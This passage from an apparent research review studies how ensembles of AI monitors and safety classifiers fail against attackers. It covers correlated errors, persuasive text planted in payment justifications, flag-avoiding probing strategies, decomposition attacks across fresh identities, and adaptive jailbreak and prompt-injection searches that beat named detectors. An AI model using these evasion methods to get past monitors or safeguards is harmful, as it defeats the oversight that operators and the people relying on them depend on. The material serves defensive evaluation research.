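Correlation between the monitors' errors shortens the attacker's search more when the monitors are good. For monitors that miss 1% of attacks, a correlation of 0.1 makes the search about 90% shorter than it would be if their errors were independent.

With three or more monitors, the correlations between pairs are no longer enough to determine how often all the monitors miss the same attack. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of attacks and no pair is correlated. If the three were fully independent, all of them would miss 0.1% of attacks, but the same pairwise figures allow anything from 0% to 1%. A developer who checks only pairs could therefore expect an attacker to need 1,000 attempts when the attacker needs 100. Recording which sets of monitors fail together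 is safer.

### How an attacker's choice of inputs changes the correlation

ρ depends on the cases as well as the monitors. Suppose two monitors both read the invoice e-mail. Each misses 2% of frauds when the invoice is genuine and 95% when it is forged, and their errors are independent within each group.

In a test with only genuine invoices, ρ is 0 and both monitors miss 0.04% of frauds. If half the invoices are forged, ρ is 0.87 and both miss 45%. An attacker who forges every invoice gets past both 90% of the time. Among these attempts ρ is 0 again, because each monitor nearly always fails regardless of what the other does. A developer who measures miss rates and correlation on one set of frauds therefore cannot use them to predict the results on another set. An attacker with feedback can exploit this without understanding the statistics, because it will notice that attempts with forged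 invoices tend to pass and make more of them.

Zanolini tested what predicts whether two monitors fail together. For each of the 66 pairs among his twelve monitors, he calculated the correlation between their errors under attack, then compared the ranking of the pairs with three possible predictors. In his follow-up study, whether two monitors read the same record predicted the ranking well (a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match). Whether they ran the same model did not (0.01), and neither did the correlation of their errors on payments that nobody had attacked (−0.11). The last result is weak evidence, because the monitors made few errors without an attack, which left little data for estimating a correlation. In the pilot, none approved any of 20 ordinary frauds, and none blocked more than 3 of 20 correct payments. A developer who tests good monitors on ordinary cases will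 also have few errors to work from.

### Failures that follow the records

The four small models behind the twelve monitors were Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. In the follow-up, Zanolini tried each attack on 40 payments and noted which monitors gave the wrong verdict on at least half of them.

On 99.9% of the 3,120 attacked frauds, the monitors that wrongly approved were all reading the same record. Text in the justification never made any of the four models approve half or more of the frauds.

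The search model does not account for the protection that separate records give. An attacker who cannot reach the vendor record will not gain access to it by making more queries, but one who controls both records may need very few attempts.

Attacks that made monitors block correct payments transferred much more widely between models. Some texts in the justification made ten of the twelve monitors block, across different models and all three records. Zanolini optimised 38 of these texts against one or two of the models. All 38 made the Ministral monitors block at least half of the correct payments, while 17 did so for Qwen, nine for Llama and none for Gemma. The effect depended more on how easily a model was persuaded than on which model the attacker had targeted. When he hid the justification from a copy of the twelve monitors, every text's effect fell to within five percentage points of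 the normal error rate. Adding a monitor that reads the justification can therefore give an attacker who wants to disrupt payments another target.

These two patterns explain why the two-record rule did well. A single forged record is usually not enough to pass a fraud, and persuaded monitors cannot outvote the rest. The rule approved no more frauds than the best weighted vote (about 0.1% for each) and blocked fewer correct payments (0.9% against 7.4%). The difference in blocked payments, 6.5 percentage points, has a 95% interval of 3.3 to 9.8 and exceeded the 5 points that Zanolini had set in advance as the smallest difference of practical interest. It was larger under four other ways of dividing the attacks between fitting and testing. When he instead left each model's texts out of the fitting data in turn, the difference ranged from 3.6 to 5.3 points and exceeded 5 points for only one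 of the four models.

Under this rule, a single mistaken approval alongside a forged record lets a fraud through. Requiring two approvals from outside any one record removed those cases but raised the share of correct payments blocked to 13.2%.

### Larger models on the same payments

Zanolini also gave 340 of the pilot's cases to four larger models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights are public. He also ran an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. He showed each model the three records from each case in turn, which gave 1,020 verdicts per model. He had not fixed the hypotheses for this part in advance, and he had optimised the attacks against the small models.

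Opus, Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict in all 1,020 cases, and were wrong exactly when the record they read was forged. Argon differed from them once. On these attacks, a second company's model reading the same record would have caught nothing the first one missed.

DeepSeek was also fooled into approving frauds only through the record it was reading, but text in the justification made it block 45% of the correct payments targeted this way. Three DeepSeek monitors that each read a different record all had this weakness, and the best rule for combining their verdicts still blocked 34.5% of correct payments in the test. Giving each monitor a different record helps against forgery, but not against text that can persuade every monitor.

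Attacks optimised against small models are a lenient test for large ones, so Zanolini ran two searches against Opus itself. The attacker saw Opus's verdicts and its stated probability of approving. One search changed none of 640 verdicts on new payments. The other used a weaker attacking model and changed 11 of 640, always by making Opus block a correct payment. Each of those 11 invoices contained a stray line that looked like a trace of tampering. When Zanolini tested that line further, Opus blocked 30% of correct payments, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek blocked none. A rule that requires every monitor to approve would block every payment Opus blocked, while the two-record rule could still approve them based on the other two records. The two searches cost about $76 in total, and nobody optimised attacks against Astra or Argon, so a more determined attacker might do better.

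### The failed worst-case hypothesis

Zanolini had also predicted that the results would allow for a rule that withstands every attack in the study. Such a rule can exist only if, for every pair of one attack that gets frauds approved and one that gets correct payments blocked, at least one monitor resists both attacks.

The prediction failed because of a single text, which the attacker had optimised against Gemma. It made ten of the twelve monitors block at least half of the correct payments. The other two both read the invoice. If only those two approve a payment, it may be correct, with the text stopping the other ten from approving it, or it may be a fraud with a forged invoice. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so any rule for combining them has to pay both or block both.

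Zanolini designed six other texts to produce this kind of failure by targeting two models at once, but none of them did. He recalculated the result on random resamples of the data to check its stability. The condition held in 75% of them, below the 80% he had required in advance, and he reports the worst-case claim for these twelve monitors as a negative result.

The condition held again after a thirteenth monitor was added, a simple program that compares the payment's fields with the vendor record and is unaffected by persuasive text. The approvals under the damaging attack then came from two records instead of one, and the condition held in every resample. The two-record rule now blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote. How much an extra monitor contributes can therefore depend more on whether it shares the others' weaknesses than on how many monitors there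 already are.

The restored condition covers only the attacks in the study. When Zanolini replayed texts from the pilot, one of them fooled a combination of monitors that no attack in the follow-up had fooled, so a list of observed failures understates what an attacker can do. An attacker who forges the vendor record and persuades every language model would still get correct payments blocked. Zanolini calculates that withstanding that attack requires three such programs on three independent records.

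### An attacker that pursued the rule's decision

One of Zanolini's experiments seems to show that the rules can withstand an attacker who learns. He had a small language model rewrite the justification for 30 rounds, with the whole rule's decision as its objective. The model attacked both the two-record rule and the best weighted vote, trying in separate runs to get frauds approved and to get correct payments blocked. It changed neither rule's decision on any of the 40 new payments tested for each goal.

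However, the attacker had almost nothing to learn from. It tried 124 texts during the searches, including the starting ones, and none got a favourable decision under either rule. This is the situation of the blind searcher with joint verdicts, for whom every failure looks the same. The attacker also received a little credit for changing individual monitors' verdicts, but too little to guide it. The best text changed 38% of the verdicts, which was worth about 0.04 points, and the search adopted a new text only if the score rose by at least 0.05. It adopted none, so Zanolini tested the attacker's starting texts on the 40 payments.

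By contrast, the most harmful of the study's existing attacks did get correct payments blocked under both rules. The failed search is therefore good evidence that a joint verdict can leave a weak attacker without guidance, but it does little to show that no such text exists.

### Optimising against two classifiers at once

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, counted how many attacks additional monitors catch. The main monitor was DeBERTa, a small classifier that scores prompts for harmful content. Up to three other classifiers scored the same prompts, and a large disagreement with DeBERTa raised an alarm. The attacker had full access to DeBERTa but ignored the others. Of its 100 attacks, 49 ended with a DeBERTa score low enough to pass.

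The best single additional classifier caught 46 of the 49 attacks (93.9%). The best pair caught 48 (98.0%), and so did all three together. This plateau is weak evidence about how detection scales with the number of monitors, because the third classifier had only one attack left to catch. The false positive rate also changed as classifiers were added. Leong set each classifier to flag 5% of clean inputs, so the group's rate could be as high as 10% with two classifiers and 15% with three. Part of the gain from adding classifiers may come from the extra alarms.

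The additional monitor gave much less protection when the attacker optimised against it too. Leong tested this with two versions of a larger DeBERTa model, saved at different points in its training, and gave the attacker full access to both. After 50 steps of optimisation, 11 of 20 prompts (55%) passed both versions, but some of these had passed at least one version before the attack. Of the 13 prompts that both versions had originally flagged, six (46%) passed both after the attack. In an earlier run, an attacker who optimised against only one version got one of six such prompts past both, but these samples are too small for a firm comparison.

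When Leong extended the search to 200 steps on the first ten prompts, the same three still failed to pass. The outcome varied with the choice of monitors. When the attacker had to keep the two scores both low and close together, it failed on 14 of 20 prompts with one pair of versions but on only 3 of 10 with another.

Two versions of one model are about as similar as two monitors can be, which makes this an easy case for the attacker. Attacks carried over less well to a different kind of monitor. Leong took 50 attacks that had succeeded against DeBERTa and tried them on Llama Guard 3, a much larger classifier with a different design. None got past it, although with 50 attempts the true success rate could still be as high as 7%. An attacker who wants to pass both classifiers would therefore have to tailor the attack to Llama Guard as well. Leong did not attack the two together, so it is unknown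 whether the second classifier would multiply the length of the search or only add to it.

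## What does a flagged attempt cost the attacker?

The searches described so far count every attempt equally. That is reasonable if the attacker only pays a fixed fee per query, but a flag can bring other losses. A social media user can upload hundreds of holiday photos without attracting attention, but if a monitor flags ten of them as pornographic, the platform may slow, review or suspend the account. An attacker may therefore prefer 10,000 attempts that draw two flags to 200 attempts that draw 150.

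### A price per attempt and a price per flag

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed a measure that separates the two expenses:

cost = (attempts × price per attempt) + (flags × price per flag)

The attacker pays fees and uses computing and time on every attempt, flagged or not. When an attempt is flagged, the attacker also has to deal with whatever the operator does in response, such as closing an account that the attacker then has to replace.

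In tests of five published attacks on image classifiers, between 50% and 84% of the attempts drew a flag. The attacker sees only the label that the classifier returns, which is equivalent to a joint verdict. Most of these attacks were designed to use as few attempts as possible. Redesigned versions drew 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags, but some needed far more attempts in total.

An attacker can learn the same amount with fewer flags by making more attempts, as a well-known puzzle shows. The task is to find the highest floor of a 10,000-storey building from which an egg survives a fall. Each drop stands for an attempt, and each broken egg for a flag. Halving the range each time takes about 14 drops and breaks about seven eggs. With only one egg, you have to go up floor by floor, which may take 10,000 drops. With two eggs, about 200 drops are enough, because you can go up 100 floors at a time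 until the first egg breaks and then check the floors in between one by one. All three methods yield 13.3 bits of information, which works out to about 2 bits per flag with halving and 13.3 bits per flag with one egg.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the two prices. The table shows typical figures per image for two of the published attacks, RayS and HopSkipJump. The researchers ran RayS against a commercial detector of sexual images and HopSkipJump against a research classifier. The last row is calculated from their reported ratios.

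| Attack | Attempts | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| RayS, original | 225 | 172 |
| RayS, redesigned | 311 | 79 |
| HopSkipJump, original | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump, redesigned | about 1,130,000 | about 610 |

The redesigned RayS makes 86 more attempts than the original and draws 93 fewer flags, so it lowers the attacker's total cost even if a flag costs only as much as an attempt. The redesigned HopSkipJump makes over a million extra attempts to avoid about 340 flags, so it lowers the total cost only if a flag costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an attempt. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that a flag costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an attempt. In that range, the RayS redesign clearly lowers the total cost, while the HopSkipJump redesign may or may not.

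They also estimated how many accounts an attacker would need. Facebook's rules at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations. At seven flags per account, the original RayS attack would need 25 accounts for one image and the redesigned version would need 12. An attacker could use fewer accounts by waiting out the restriction. The commercial detector imposed no penalties, so the experiment did not test how a platform would respond.

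The redesigned attacks assume that only flagged attempts use up the attacker's resources, but unflagged attempts can use up more. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of an attack that makes a million unflagged attempts for every 100 flags. If a platform closes an account after ten flags, the 100 flags use up 10 accounts. If the platform also limits each account to 2,400 posts a day and the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches that limit, the unflagged attempts use up about 400. This example assumes the attacker is in a hurry, since ten accounts could send a million posts in six weeks.

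Their framework takes the ratio between the costs of flagged and unflagged attempts as an input and plans the search to keep the expected total cost low. When the two costs are equal, it halves the range as usual. As the cost of a flag rises, it more often chooses attempts that will probably pass. When a flagged attempt costs 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, ordinary halving costs about 2.5 times as much as this search. For complete attacks, the researchers report improvements of up to 40% in some settings, but only small ones when a flagged attempt costs two or five times as much as an unflagged one.

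All these experiments used image classifiers, where an attacker can change the input in tiny steps. Salmani and colleagues expect their method to be hard to adapt to language models, because text does not allow such gradual changes. An attacker could make the same exchange against a payment monitor with a numerical limit, but perhaps not against one that reads a justification.

### Whether anyone would notice

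Even 79 flags may be too many. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues criticise research on evasion attacks for letting the attacker query a model freely while ignoring the security around it. They argue that probing stands out clearly from ordinary use, and that simple detection techniques could stop many attacks before they start. One example is a published attack on a system that detects improper access to hospital records. To carry it out, a nurse or doctor would first have to request access to the detection model, and that request would itself look suspicious.

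The same objection applies to the redesigned attacks. A reviewer who saw 79 flags on near-identical versions of one image would probably realise that someone was attacking the system. The unflagged attempts may also reveal the attack, because they resemble one another. Some defences, including Blacklight, are designed to detect such sequences of similar queries, and Debenedetti and colleagues did not design their attacks to evade these defences.

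However, visibility helps the defender only if someone sees the attempts together and acts in time. Some attacks are short (typically under 100 queries in *JevBreak*), and attackers can spread longer ones over many accounts and weeks.

### A rule that suspends accounts

Suppose an attacker must draw 300 flags to succeed, and the operator suspends an account at its third flag. The attack then uses up 100 accounts. But the same rule also suspends harmless users. If the monitor flags 1% of a harmless user's messages, that user will reach a third flag after 300 messages on average, and almost certainly within 1,000.

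A higher limit protects more harmless users but makes the attack cheaper. The table assumes that false alarms occur independently.

| Flags before suspension | Accounts the attack uses | Chance of suspending a harmless user within 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 30 | 54% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 10 | less than one in a million |

False alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly among users, so a limit of 20 flags could block some legitimate users quickly, even though it looks like a reasonable compromise. A security engineer whose normal work resembles an attack might have a false positive rate of 5% and reach 20 flags after about 400 messages. Old flags also have to expire, or the average user would reach the limit after 2,000 messages. But if the operator allows up to 19 flags in any 1,000 messages, an attacker can collect 300 flags on one account by spreading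 them over about 16,000 messages, which takes longer but avoids losing the account.

With an ensemble, the operator can also use different rules for blocking and suspending. The operator could block an attempt when any of three monitors flags it, but count it towards suspension only when at least two do. If each monitor misses 10% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless cases, with independent errors, as assumed in the first section, the stricter rule still counts 97% of attack attempts. A harmless user would draw about 0.3 counted flags in 1,000 messages instead of 30, so even a limit of three would suspend only about 0.4% of harmless users.

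This advantage would disappear if the three monitors always flagged the same harmless messages, because the average user would again draw 10 counted flags. The stricter count also misses an attacker who has got past two monitors and is working on the third, since those attempts draw only one flag each.

### When the operator cannot link the attempts

Counting flags per account works only if the operator can link the accounts an attacker uses. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can always obtain a new identity with no visible connection to the old ones. The attacker needs answers to several requests that are each acceptable alone and harmful only in combination. A monitor that judges one request at a time has no good reason to flag any of them, so a defence has to remember earlier requests.

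The researchers built 91 synthetic programming tasks of this kind, which require 365 pieces of code in total, and generated 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They used most of the tasks to set up the defences and the attacker and kept 21 for testing. They also tested on 23 further tasks from families that no defence had seen. A defence counted as usable if it blocked at most 1% of these harmless requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

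They tested eight practical defences, six of which used information from earlier requests. On the 21 test tasks, the best usable defence let 97.6% of attacks succeed when the attacker had one attempt at each request. On the new families, every usable defence let at least 99% succeed.

The researchers then let the attacker try again after a block, using a different request for the same code and a new identity. The next table shows the attack success rate on the new families when harmless requests for the same code were most common. The last row shows a privileged defence that was told which piece of code each request would provide.

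| What the defence remembers | Harmless requests for the same code blocked | One attempt | Up to two | Up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A running summary of related requests | 16.3% | 37.9% | 52.1% | 67.9% |
| Which known pieces of code it has released | 5.5% | 72.9% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| Earlier requests, compared with known harmful tasks | 1.3% | 94.0% | 100% | 100% |
| An exact record for each identity | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

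The first three defences exceeded the 1% limit, and attacks still succeeded more often with each attempt. The attack success rate reached 100% by the second attempt against all the usable defences. Remembering did help when harmless requests for the same code were rare. The running summary then stayed within the limits and held the attack success rate to 39.8% on one attempt, though it rose to 84.2% with up to five.

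New identities were the main resource the attacker used up, and it needed few of them. With up to five attempts per piece of code, an attack used 3.5 to 5.4 identities on average, depending on the defence.

### The cost to legitimate users

The exact record shows that better recognition of requests would not solve the problem. The defence stopped no attacks when it kept a separate record for each identity, because no identity collected a complete set of pieces. With one record for all users, it stopped every attack made with a single attempt at each request, but it also blocked 22% of the harmless requests for the same code on the test tasks and 25% on the new families, because it treated pieces requested by unrelated people as parts of one attack.

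Sun and colleagues calculated how well any defence could do if attack requests looked exactly like harmless ones. To stop a task, the defence must refuse everyone at least one of the pieces the task requires. If it chooses the least requested piece in each task, stopping all 91 tasks blocks 1,998 of the 11,393 harmless requests, or 17.5%. A defence that can block at most 1% of harmless requests stops only 5.7% of attack campaigns, so the attack success rate stays at 94.3%.

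A defence can do much better if harmless users return under accounts the operator recognises and attackers use new ones. An ideal defence that restricts newcomers could then stop every one-attempt attack while blocking about 0.8% of harmless requests. If the defence can block no more than 1% of harmless requests, the attack success rate rises to 37% when everyone gets two attempts and to 92% when everyone gets 16.

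This rise depends on how the operator measures harm to users. If the 1% limit applies to blocked requests, harmless users who retry after a block use up more of it each time they are blocked again. If it applies instead to the share of users who never get an answer, the researchers' formula gives the same attack success rate however many retries are allowed, so the claim that retries defeat even an ideal defence no longer holds.

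Another weakness of practical defences is that they may give different verdicts on different requests for the same code. In a test to confirm that the benchmark could recognise a working defence, the defence that recorded released code stopped every attack on the first attempt. One retry raised the average attack success rate to 98.9% among the cases within the 1% limit.

In 3,072 simulated settings, an attacker that always presented its requests in the same way had a median success rate of 47.2% with one attempt at each request. An attacker that had learned from the joint allow or block verdicts on its own requests reached 99.4%, close to the 99.8% of one that knew each option's true chance of passing. The defences did not change while the attacker learned, and a block did not make later attempts harder, so the result shows how much an attacker can learn when flags have no consequences.

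Stricter thresholds stopped more attacks. The researchers retuned the practical defences on the new families themselves, so the results are optimistic. The best practical defence allowed 96.3% of one-attempt attacks when it blocked 1% of harmless requests for the same code, and 60.3% when it blocked 10%. No defence stopped every attack without blocking at least 65.4% of the harmless requests.

This matters more if such requests are common. If one harmless request in 1,000 asks for the same code as an attack, blocking a quarter of those requests affects only 0.025% of harmless traffic. An operator might accept that, although all the blocked requests would come from people who do this kind of work.

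The practical defences were also weaker than a well-funded operator could build. Four of the six that kept track of earlier requests relied on a small language model with 2 billion parameters, which read only the first 400 characters of each request. In almost all the harmless requests, the question came after that point. These results are therefore weak evidence about stronger monitors, but the exact record and the calculation do not depend on those models.

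### What detection across sessions can recover

An attacker's use of the answers may still provide some evidence that separate requests share a purpose. In *FragBench*, Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) recreated 24 cyberattack campaigns from published incident reports. They divided each campaign into requests spread over separate sessions, ran them in an isolated test environment and recorded every use of a software tool. A monitor that judged one request at a time performed close to chance because they had selected requests that it accepted.

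Seven detectors then looked for connections between the recorded events, such as a shared session, file or web address. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 out of 1. F1 combines the share of attack events caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

The overall scores partly reflect how common attack events were in the test. For individual campaigns, the best detector's F1 score ranged from 0.06 to 0.81. A score of 0.06 means about 30 false alarms for every attack event caught. Nearly all the test events in that campaign were harmless, so the detector's accuracy of about 95% implies that it flagged around 5% of harmless events, five times the false positive rate in the suspension example.

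The harmless data may also have made the task easier. A language model wrote the harmless records, simulating the tool runs, while the attack records came from actual runs. The detectors could have learned to tell simulated records from real ones. Mehta and colleagues matched the two sets in several respects, such as length, but acknowledge that other differences may remain.

The detectors in *FragBench* use records of tool activity, which the defences in the study of unlinkable identities did not have, so the two results are consistent. An operator gets these records when the attacker runs the tools on the operator's system, but not when the attacker takes the answers elsewhere. The detectors analyse the records after the tools have run, so they can support an investigation or a suspension but cannot prevent the first harmful action. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could break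 most of the links the detectors use by changing identities and resources. They added a link based on the similarity of tool inputs, but report no separate test of it.

### When probing exposes the attacker

Flags deter an attacker most when a flagged identity is hard to replace. A fraudster who needs 100 supplier accounts may have to register 100 companies and open a bank account for each, and the paying company can check every one. On a chat service with free registration, 100 accounts may require little more than 100 e-mail addresses. Operators can make identities harder to replace by requiring payment, verified credentials or an established reputation, but Sun and colleagues note that such measures also restrict access for legitimate users. A monitored AI agent may have no replacement identity, so it could lose access permanently after a single flag.

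In a prompt injection, the flags may count against the wrong party. If text planted in an invoice causes a company's agent to propose a fraudulent payment, the operator records the flag against the agent or the supplier. Suspending either one disrupts legitimate business, and the attacker can still plant text in another invoice.

An attacker can also avoid flags while probing by practising on a similar model of its own, so that the real monitor sees only the finished attack. Debenedetti and colleagues note that such attacks succeed less often, because the attacker has not fitted them to the target. But *STACK* reports one that worked even though it was prepared without access to the pipeline. Limiting how many flags an attacker can draw gives no protection against this approach, so the ensemble has to catch the attack the first time it sees it.

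## How far do tests with fixed attacks overstate robustness?

When an attacker prepares an attack elsewhere and sends it once, the operator has no earlier flags to go on. Developers usually estimate how many such attacks a monitor would catch by running a static test, and the result can be far too optimistic. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

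Gaps like this have three main causes. The fixed attacks were developed against other targets, testers usually try each one only once, and the developer may have tuned the defence on the same attacks or similar ones.

### Attacks made for other targets

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how well successful attacks on one model carry over to another. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a language model does a job using material that an attacker partly controls. Some of the jobs resemble monitoring, such as reviewing an expense claim or rating a vendor's security, although no separate monitor watches the model. The attacker is another language model with up to 15 attempts. It receives its earlier attempts, the target's replies and feedback from the scoring program. The target has no memory of earlier attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each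 served as both attacker and target.

The researchers saved the inputs from 62 successful attacks and replayed them three times against each of the three models. The replays succeeded 67.2% of the time against the original target, but only 11.8% of the time against the other two models. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while attacks that had worked on Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A developer who tested GPT-5.4 with the saved Gemini attacks would therefore measure an attack success rate of about 5%, mostly because the attacks suited a different model.

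An unsuitable attack can make a useless safeguard look perfect. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. These included a likelihood filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and a guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. They tried 100 harmful requests in three forms: the plain request, the request with one fixed addition prepared in advance, and a prompt that a search had optimised for that request. The table shows the share of prompts blocked by each of the five safeguards that return a block decision.

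| Safeguard | Plain requests | Requests with the fixed addition | Optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Simple statistic on the prompt's word fragments | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Probe on an early layer | 21% | 0% | 0% |

Neither the likelihood filter nor the middle-layer probe blocked any optimised prompts. A developer who tested only with the fixed addition would still conclude that the filter stops everything, while one who tested only with plain requests would dismiss the filter and trust the probe.

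A fixed attack can also be too weak to test a defence. Nasr and colleagues ran a standard prompt injection against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no defence, and it never succeeded, so any defence added to that model would have passed the same test. Their adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

### One attempt and many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

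1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 79% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs about 0.7/p attempts for an even chance of success. Nasr and colleagues ran a public competition in which people attacked AI agents for prize money. In one challenge with GPT-5 Mini, about 0.2% of submissions succeeded, but participants eventually beat every challenge.

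The formula also assumes that every attack goal is equally hard. Suppose instead that one goal in 1,000 is always achievable and the other 999 never are. A test with one attempt per goal again gives an attack success rate of 0.1%, but the rate stays at 0.1% even after a thousand attempts at each goal. The static test gives the same result in both cases, so the developer cannot use it to predict how quickly the risk will grow with more attempts.

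In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, the attack success rate on the first attempt was 0% against Opus, 0% against GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. After up to 15 attempts, it reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and it was still rising. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

Repetition alone could account for much of this rise. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 14% of the time, close to the figure for Gemini. The researchers made 315 first attempts against each model, too few to rule out a rate near 1% for Opus and GPT-5.4 as well. These totals do not show whether the attacker learned from the replies.

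A test that allows many attempts can still be undemanding if the attacker is weak. Opus succeeded in 16.8% of its attacks, Gemini in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%, so a developer who used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have measured a success rate less than a third of Opus's. The scoring rule also affected the results. When a broader rule searched the whole of each reply for prohibited content, the number of successes rose from 108 to 152 out of 945, and Opus moved from the most robust target to second place.

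### Defences tuned on known attacks

Developers often train a defence on examples of attacks and then test it on similar ones. Nasr and colleagues argue that this is especially risky in security, because real attackers will look for attacks that the training examples don't cover. They report that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

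One of their comparisons is between Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, a version of it trained to resist prompt injection. The training cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 35% to 5%, but it cut the success rate of an adaptive search with up to 800 queries only from 100% to 96%. It did slow the search, raising the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.

The usual precaution is to hold some attacks back from training. Kanwat (2026) did this with unusual care in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*. He trained a small guard model to resist a class of attack that had often fooled it, then tested it on attacks whose structure and wording were both absent from the training data. The attack success rate fell from 75.0% for the original guard to 0.8–1.6% for two trained versions.

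Kanwat then gave an attacker full knowledge of the defence and access to the guard's score. The attacker got 47 of 50 harmful requests past the guard within 300 calls to it per request. The held-out attacks had differed from the training attacks in many ways, but all of them shared one feature with more than 98% of the training attacks. Most of the attacks the attacker found lacked that feature. Holding attacks back from training protects against overfitting to a feature only if the developer thought to vary that feature.

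The held-out test also didn't reveal a difference between two designs. Kanwat trained another version that marked where the untrusted text began and ended, using symbols that the text itself could not contain. Held-out attacks succeeded against this version 0.9% of the time, about as often as against the others. The attacker who saw scores beat it on 34 of 50 items, compared with 47 without the markers. Each figure comes from one trained model, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but a developer relying on the held-out test would have seen little reason to add the markers.

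The rise from about 1% to 94% partly reflects a change in what Kanwat counted. The lower figure is the share of individual attacks that worked, while the higher one is the share of items on which at least one of up to 300 attempts worked. If each attempt had an independent 0.8% chance, at least one of 300 would succeed on 91% of items. But the attempts were far from independent. Another search, which tried 684 prepared variants without using scores, succeeded on 4 of 50 items, when the same formula gives over 99%. More attempts of the kind that the guard had learned to resist helped little, and the attacker needed different ones.

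### Earlier results on combined defences

Researchers studying image classifiers met the same problem before language models became common. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether several weak defences could add up to a strong one. They distinguished a static adversary, who knows the classifier but is unaware of any defence, from an adaptive one, who also knows the defence.

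He and colleagues examined three combinations of defenses. Two were designed so that their components would cover each other's weaknesses, and He and colleagues assembled the third from three unrelated detectors. One of the designed combinations, feature squeezing, had detected fixed attacks with 99.74% accuracy in its developers' test. An adaptive attacker with full access defeated all three with only small changes to the images.

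To compare the combinations with their members, He and colleagues measured how much an attacker had to alter an image to evade detection. Evading the three unrelated detectors together took hardly more alteration than evading the strongest one alone. These attackers could inspect every component and work on all of them at once, so we can't infer from this result how many attempts an attacker would need if they saw only the ensemble's joint verdicts.

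A more recent case is Ensemble Everything Everywhere, an image classifier that combines predictions from several of its internal layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked it with full access in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, a standard attack succeeded on 52% of images, while an attack adapted to the defence succeeded on more than 85%.

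Those percentages make the gap look smaller than it was, because both include the roughly 36% of images that the classifier got wrong without any attack. The standard attack removed about a quarter of the classifier's correct answers, and the adapted attack removed almost four-fifths. Part of the difference came from effort, since running an ordinary attack for longer reduced accuracy from 48% to 35%. Adapting the attack to the defence reduced it to 14%.

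Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the original evaluation's attack was strong enough to be informative. They modified the classifier so that a successful attack existed for every image, then ran the original attack on it. The attack succeeded only 60% of the time, so its failures against the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

Adaptive tests can also understate robustness. The first version of this re-test overstated the attack's success because a programming error allowed changes to the images ten times larger than the rules permitted. One of the defence's developers found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

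### Detectors under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack: methods that calculate changes from the model's internal values, reinforcement learning, automated search, and human attackers. On each defence, they ran only the ones they thought most likely to work. Four of the twelve defences were detectors that flag prompt injections, so they are the most similar to the monitors in an ensemble.

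The automated search received each detector's flag and confidence score and could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The table compares this search with a fixed attack, both run against agents using GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Detector | Gemini: fixed attack | Gemini: search | Gemini: median queries | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search | GPT-5 Mini: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
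| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |

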